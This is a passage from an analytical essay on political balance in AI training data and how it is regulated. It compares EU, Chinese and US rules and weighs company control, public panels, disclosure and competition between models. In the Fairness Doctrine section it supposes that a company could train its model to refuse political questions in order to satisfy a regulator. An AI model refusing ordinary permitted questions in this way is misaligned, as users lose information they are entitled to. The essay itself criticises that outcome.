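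Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027. The Commission's template includes the names of large public datasets and a list of the web domains that supplied the most text, which for larger companies means the top 10%. An outsider could use the list to see whether a company relied heavily on one newspaper or forum. But the list doesn't show how often the company repeated each source in training, and a small motorists' forum probably wouldn't appear.

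China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require developers to improve the accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data and to prevent discrimination when they select it. They also require the services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system.

A 2024 Chinese technical standard can increase the number of sources in a corpus while limiting the positions they take. Developers should use several sources for each language and combine foreign sources with domestic ones. They must reject a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, a category that includes violations of core socialist values. A collection of essays in favour of multi-party elections could therefore add a missing viewpoint and still be rejected.

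| Official text | Status | Rule for data | Rule for answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order and OMB guidance | In force for federal purchases | Agencies may ask about training | Truthful and neutral |
| GSA contract clause | Draft, June 2026 | Models "developed" under the principles | Truthful and neutral |
| FTC policy statement | Proposed, July 2026 | Only where training distorts answers | No undisclosed ideological steering |
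| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponement proposed | Representative and checked for bias | No rule on political balance |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force for new models | Public summary | No rule on political balance |
| China's Interim Measures | In force | Accurate and diverse | Core socialist values |

### Companies or governments

One argument for leaving these decisions to companies is that they have to handle questions nobody anticipated. Stray cites research in which models' answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to depended on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani. No legislature could write a rule for every such case. In the United States, companies also have a right to free speech, and Fisher and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has treated content moderation decisions as protected speech.

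The main objection is that a few companies would then settle political questions for a huge number of people. Fisher and colleagues warn that these companies' incentives may conflict with the public interest. The companies can change their policies to please whoever holds power. Stray also doubts that any product designer could define the right moral stance on every issue in every country. Companies can partly answer the main objection by publishing their standards, but users would still have no vote on them.

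Governments can bind every company, and voters in a democracy can remove their government. Government rules on data can protect people from discrimination without judging political opinions, as Article 10 does. The danger is greater when a government defines neutrality, because it then assesses speech about itself. EPIC, a privacy group, and its partners object that GSA's draft would let the government use its own benchmarks to test whether models meet an undefined standard. A company that failed could lose a contract, which would give it a reason to adopt the administration's views.

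Critics of the FTC's proposal come from different parts of the political spectrum. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, and its partners argue that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the agency a judge of which answers are accurate enough. The libertarian Cato Institute agrees with the FTC that state laws raise free-speech problems, but urges the agency to be restrained about its own powers. Their shared concern suggests that the objection isn't only about who currently runs the FTC.

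Requiring balance can also reduce political discussion. From 1949, the American Fairness Doctrine required licensed broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting viewpoints. Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture* reports that many people believe the doctrine led broadcasters to avoid controversy. An AI company could respond to a similar rule by training its model to refuse political questions. That would satisfy a regulator who counted slanted answers, but leave users with less information.

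### Public participation

Members of the public could help set the standards. A randomly selected panel could choose between general rules, such as whether to limit how much text one author contributes. Panelists would first see how each rule changes a sample of the corpus, so they wouldn't need to read trillions of tokens. People who have to live with the result would make the decision, and the panel could include residents who never post online.

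But whoever designs the process keeps a good deal of power, because they choose which rules the panel considers, which experts it hears and what the sample contains. Fisher and colleagues also warn that democratic methods need a lot of resources and can favour the majority. If 90% of a panel speaks the national language, it might vote for a rule that removes a minority's text. Requiring approval from each group would protect the minority, but the organisers would still have to decide which groups get a veto.

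Volunteer projects have a different weakness, because people with time, expertise and an internet connection are the most likely to join. BigScience drew on researchers from many countries, but researchers aren't representative of their countries' populations. Participation therefore works best when organizers make some effort to find people who wouldn't volunteer on their own.

### Disclosure

Disclosure is useful even if people haven't agreed on a standard of balance. If a developer publishes the sources in a corpus, one critic can compare them with public opinion and another with the scientific evidence. Ceron and colleagues argue that policymakers should require more openness about data, because models' stances are closely associated with those in their training text. They could study only models with public training data, so nobody can repeat their work on most commercial models.

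Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" for each model. It would show economic and social leanings separately and list possible sources of bias, including the training data and the people who built and tested the model. Different countries would have different versions. They admit they haven't settled who should write the label or what it should contain. A label that placed a model on a left-right scale would bring back the problem of choosing a midpoint.

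A more useful disclosure about a corpus would include each source's share of the training text, counting repeats, along with the filtering rules and samples of what they removed. Outsiders could then check the corpus against the four standards. Companies would object that this reveals trade secrets, and people who want to plant text could learn which kinds of pages get through the filters. Giving independent researchers access under confidentiality agreements would reduce both risks, but the public would have to trust those researchers.

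The main objection to disclosure is that it doesn't remove the bias. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which models influenced people's political decisions even when those people knew the models were biased. Most users will never read a list of datasets either. Disclosure is therefore more likely to help by informing journalists, researchers and rival companies than by changing how ordinary users read an answer.

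### Competition between models

If no single model can be neutral, people could choose between models with different leanings, as they do between newspapers. Fisher and colleagues call this neutrality through diversity, and define it as

Var(M₁(x), M₂(x), …, Mₙ(x)) > k,

where Mᵢ(x) is model i's answer to question x, and k is a minimum level of variation. Suppose three models favour the congestion charge with probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. The variance is about 0.107. If all three favoured it with a probability of 62%, the variance would be zero, and switching between them would give users no new perspective.

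An advantage of competition is that nobody has to approve one standard for everyone. But people could still read mostly one view, even if the models differ. The variance in the example would still be 0.107 if 95% of people used the model that nearly always favoured the charge. Stray argues that partisan models would direct people into comfortable filter bubbles, and wouldn't settle how a model with a very large and varied audience should answer by default.

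Competing companies may also produce less variety than their branding suggests. Fisher and colleagues note that most current models lean liberal. A company can use post-training to give its model a distinctive political voice, but if it trained on much the same web pages as its rivals, its model may contain little more information than theirs about the views those pages leave out. Competition is more likely to widen the range of arguments if some companies or communities collect text that the others don't have. Collecting that text is hardest to fund when the people whose views are missing are few or poor.
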